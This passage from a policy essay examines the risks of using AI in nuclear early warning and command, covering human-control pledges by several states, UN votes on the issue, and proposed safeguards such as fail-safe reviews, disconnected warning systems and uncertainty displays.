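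More accurate tracking could make a crisis worse. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned that continuously tracking another state's nuclear forces with AI could erode that state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. If Chinese commanders believed that American software had found their mobile launchers, they would have good reason to move them or plan to fire them before losing them. The software might then classify the movement as preparation for an attack. Unlike the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, this error could result from accurate tracking.

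### Targeting software in the war against Iran

Agahi reports that the American military used AI in the 2026 war against Iran to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which made targeting much faster. Maven, the Pentagon's best-known program for such work, began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. The opening American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader and many of its senior commanders. The New Republic argues that this success will tempt American commanders to use the same technology in nuclear operations.

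That could happen without anyone deciding to build a nuclear AI system. The Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, according to Kimball, so software bought for conventional war could end up supplying information to nuclear commanders. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop were similarly concerned that once AI became normal in conventional operations, people might start using its analyses for purposes nobody had planned or tested.

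Success against Iran is weak evidence that AI can give strategic warning. Software that locates a headquarters or a missile factory is looking for something that exists, and after a strike photographs usually show whether it was there. Officers can collect hundreds of such results in a few weeks and correct the software. They can't check a forecast that another country is about to attack in this way if the United States acts on it first, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with after a mistaken strike, whereas Russia, China and North Korea have them.

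The war also showed how deadly mistakes in ordinary targeting can be. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites it as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly verifying the underlying intelligence. An outdated map or a human error could produce the same result, so the strike alone does not prove that the software was at fault. But a commander who approves targets faster than analysts can check them is less likely to catch an error, whether it comes from the software, a map or a person.

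### What governments have promised

Officials often describe the rule of human control as keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must take or approve a given decision. Governments word the rule differently, and the wording determines how much of the work they have agreed to reserve for humans. The table shows the main statements, most of which Kimball collected.

| Date | State | What the statement covers |
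|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, United Kingdom and France | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | United States and China | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| 2024 | United States, in law | "Positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" |
| May 2026 | Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
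| 2026 | United States | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| October 2026 | India | "The decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" |

The most important word in the table is "informing". France, the United Kingdom and the United States used it in a joint paper for the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the American nuclear policy published that October contained almost the same promise. The word appears to cover the people who interpret a warning as well as the president who responds to it. But the promise doesn't specify what those people have to do, so an officer who spent ten seconds approving a computer's summary would count as "involved" in informing the president.

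In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and said that both countries should consider the risks of military AI carefully. China did not promise that people would control the analysis behind the decision. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the agreement "low-hanging fruit", since national leaders were never likely to hand such a decision to a machine. Vaddi and McGuire, the former American officials interviewed by ChinaTalk, treat it as only a starting point.

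The 2024 American law covers how a president's decision is carried out. It makes it US policy that AI must not compromise the principle that people take positive action to carry out the president's orders. A missile crew would comply with this policy if it turned its keys on the orders of a president who had acted on a false computer assessment. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have introduced a bill that would require human oversight of the processes that inform a launch as well as those that carry it out.

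The rule became more widely accepted in 2026, when Russia and India made statements on human control. The federation's workshop had noted in 2025 that four of the five major nuclear states had already made such political statements. Russia included its own in a May 2026 conference report on how it was carrying out the Non-Proliferation Treaty, calling human involvement an "immutable constant" against a background of technological progress. The American report to the same conference kept the promise about "informing", so this part of the policy survived the change from Biden to Trump. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India made its statement at the United Nations in October.

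Other efforts have gone backwards. In 2023 the State Department proposed a political declaration on military AI. Its first draft included the promise of human control over informing and executing nuclear decisions, but the published version left it out. Kimball adds that American diplomacy on the declaration has stalled under the second Trump administration, and that the major nuclear states have held no sustained talks on how each would put human control into practice.

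### Votes at the United Nations

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution, which does not bind states, demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies confirming that such systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons, and to explain how they would carry out those policies.

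The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Three of the states that voted against had promised human control three years earlier, and Russia declared its support for the principle five months after the vote.

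The resolution went beyond what these states had promised because it covered the whole command system, including sensors and communications, whereas most national statements concern the launch decision. The Assembly also described the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, language that nuclear states often resist. Either point could have lost the resolution votes, but neither explanation is confirmed.

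*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States objected to a broader resolution on military AI, separate from the nuclear one, because it might lead to a "global governance regime" for the technology. A committee of the Assembly had approved both resolutions on the same day in November, the broader one by 166 to 5 and the nuclear one by 115 to 8. The United States had supported a similar version of the broader resolution in 2024.

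The disagreement continued in October 2026, when the United States said the United Nations was the wrong place to discuss military superintelligence, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. At the same session Pakistan said armies were already using AI to identify targets, and warned that without human control AI would make difficult problems worse. On 4 December the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) notes that the nuclear powers did not attend.

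### A human decision based on a computer's assessment

A president can keep full authority to launch and still have little independent knowledge of whether an attack is coming. Software may already have chosen which reports reached the briefing, estimated the chance of attack, and drawn up the response options. Kimball is concerned that in a short crisis leaders could receive a menu of targets devised by an algorithm. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams writes that it is unclear what meaningful human control is if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that they need it to keep pace.

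A simple example shows how this could go wrong even if the software were accurate. An alarm from the invented detector used earlier multiplies the odds of attack by 990. On a calm day the odds before the alarm are 1 to 9,999. Suppose that a diplomatic quarrel has made an attack ten times as likely, and that the software takes this into account when it assesses the alarm:

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 10 \times 990 \approx 0.99$$

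The odds are about even, so the screen shows a 50% chance of attack. The president also knows about the quarrel, assumes that the 50% comes from the sensors alone, and raises the odds by the same factor of ten. The odds become 9.9 to 1, or a 91% chance. The president has counted the quarrel twice, although the software worked as designed and nobody broke the rule of human control.

Human staff can also make this mistake, but a president can ask an officer what the assessment includes and usually get a one-sentence answer. If a large machine-learning model has combined satellite data, news reports and past crises in one calculation, its operators may be unable to separate them in the few minutes available.

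The rule still prevents a different and worse failure, in which a false alarm leads to a launch that nobody can stop. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have already argued that the United States needs its own version of Perimeter. They also describe how a state could try to make a nuclear threat more believable by letting a computer decide whether to launch. Russia might invade Estonia, for example, and announce that its weapons would fire automatically if NATO intervened. Normally NATO could doubt that Russian leaders would carry out a threat that meant their own destruction, but an automatic system would leave those leaders no chance to change their minds.

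A commitment against automatic launch is therefore worth having, particularly if several governments make it together. But outsiders cannot inspect the software in a Russian or American command post to check whether the commitment has been kept. Human control also protects against a false alarm only if the person has some reason to doubt it. Petrov had reason to doubt the alarm in 1983 because it showed only five missiles and he distrusted the new system. If he had seen only a well-written computer assessment that explained away the low number, his authority to call the alarm false would have helped much less.

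Several writers think that the fear of automatic launch has drawn attention away from this problem. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that researchers and policymakers are neglecting more realistic threats. An article in War on the Rocks says that avoiding a "Skynet" scenario, in which AI takes over the weapons, "does little to reduce the real risks of unintended nuclear launches". That is somewhat overstated, since an automatic system could itself produce an unintended launch. But the rule of human control does almost nothing about the errors in the Soviet watch lists or the American estimates of 1984, where people already made all the decisions.

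### Safeguards and the errors they would catch

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) called for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards". Kimball proposes keeping AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from the systems that can launch weapons. A disconnected program could not send a launch order, whether through a fault or because a hacker had taken it over. He would also forbid using AI to help select nuclear targets. Neither measure would prevent a launch based on a false assessment, because a person who believed the assessment could still order one.

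In a fail-safe review, a team independent of the people who run the nuclear system periodically examines it for ways an accidental, mistaken or unauthorised launch could occur. Such a team could have discovered before November 1979 that NORAD was testing software on computers connected to its live displays. Today it could start by listing every program that supplies information to nuclear commanders, including those bought for conventional war. Williams warns that AI may undermine assumptions earlier reviewers made, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Companies also replace AI models every few months, so a review every few years would often describe software no longer in use. A new review should follow any change of model or data source, even if that delays the upgrade.

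Another approach is to judge each use of AI by its risk. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop saw little danger in AI that schedules maintenance, and more in AI that helps with war plans, targeting or decisions. They thought AI was most useful where the stakes were low, real data existed and people could check the results, and riskiest where the opposite was true. They counted predicting an adversary's behaviour among the risky uses. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) similarly describes benefits in maintenance and planning but warns that some risks are inherent in machine learning.

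The workshop classed early warning as a low-stakes use, which is hard to accept after the false alerts of 1979 and 1980. The label makes more sense as a judgement about how easily engineers can test the software. A framework based on stakes alone would either ban useful detection software or wrongly classify it as harmless. Testability and stakes should therefore be rated separately, with the strictest limits on uses such as predicting a first strike, which are dangerous and almost impossible to test. At the time of the workshop, the United States had no agreed guidance or measures for such decisions.

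Independent sensors catch false detections, but only if the software that combines them does not introduce an error of its own. Suppose that satellites and radars each give a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, and that their errors are unrelated. Both will be wrong together on 1 day in a million. Now suppose that a program combines their data and on 1 day in 10,000 produces a convincing false attack from good data:

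$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} + \frac{1}{10{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{9{,}900}$$

False alarms have become about a hundred times more frequent, although neither sensor has got worse. If the raw satellite and radar readings were kept on separate screens, officers could notice that the readings showed nothing. Agahi describes AI programs that look for unusual patterns in sensor readings to identify faulty equipment, and others that compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles. Run as separate checks, these programs could give officers reason to doubt an alarm like the one in 1983, but could not raise an alarm themselves.

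A display that shows uncertainty could prevent a president from counting the same political tension twice. A single figure of 50% hides how much comes from the sensors and how much from the political situation. The display could show that the sensor evidence multiplies the odds of attack by 990. If the chance of an attack that day had seemed to be 1 in 10,000 before the alarm, it would now be 9%; if it had seemed to be 1 in 100, it would now be 91%. The president would then see that the answer depended on a judgement made before the alarm. But the figure of 990 would be only as good as the tests behind it. A detector can look reliable because its designers never thought of sunlight on high clouds, and a precise display would make that error more persuasive. The display should therefore also list what could fool the detector.

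To counter automation bias, warning crews could practise as pilots have, in exercises where the AI assessment is sometimes wrong and the raw data shows why. The exercises would also need to include attacks the AI misses and warnings it gets right, or officers might learn to reject all of its assessments. Trainers would have to use separate equipment, given how often test data reached NORAD's live displays. The exercises would be of little use to analysts estimating a foreign leader's intentions, who may have no raw data to check.

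Countries could also exchange warning data. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to set up a joint centre in Moscow for information on missile launches, but never opened it. It would have been most useful for real but harmless launches such as the Norwegian rocket, and less useful when each side suspected the other of attacking, because an attacker would send reassuring data too. Notices given days before a test are better evidence, since a warning crew can compare them with the time and direction of the launch. Kimball proposes that nuclear states also regularly tell a group of government experts how they use AI in nuclear command. That could reduce false beliefs about automatic launch systems, although states would be unlikely to reveal exactly how their warning software works.

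More time to decide would catch the widest range of false alarms, because a president could wait and see that no warheads arrived. Supporters of AI often say that faster analysis would provide more time, but the workshop participants thought it might instead encourage quick decisions and speed up the conflict. They recommended comparing AI with other ways of gaining time before adopting it. If software saved two minutes of analysis, a president with seven minutes to decide would have nine. A policy of not launching until warheads had landed would remove the deadline, but a real attack would destroy many silo missiles. The United States could withstand that loss better than most countries because it keeps many warheads on submarines. Kimball favours moving away from prompt retaliation.

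Extra minutes would do little to correct a mistaken belief that had formed over months. The Board's comparative risk assessment is more useful for that, particularly if the people who prepare the competing explanations do not all use the same AI model.
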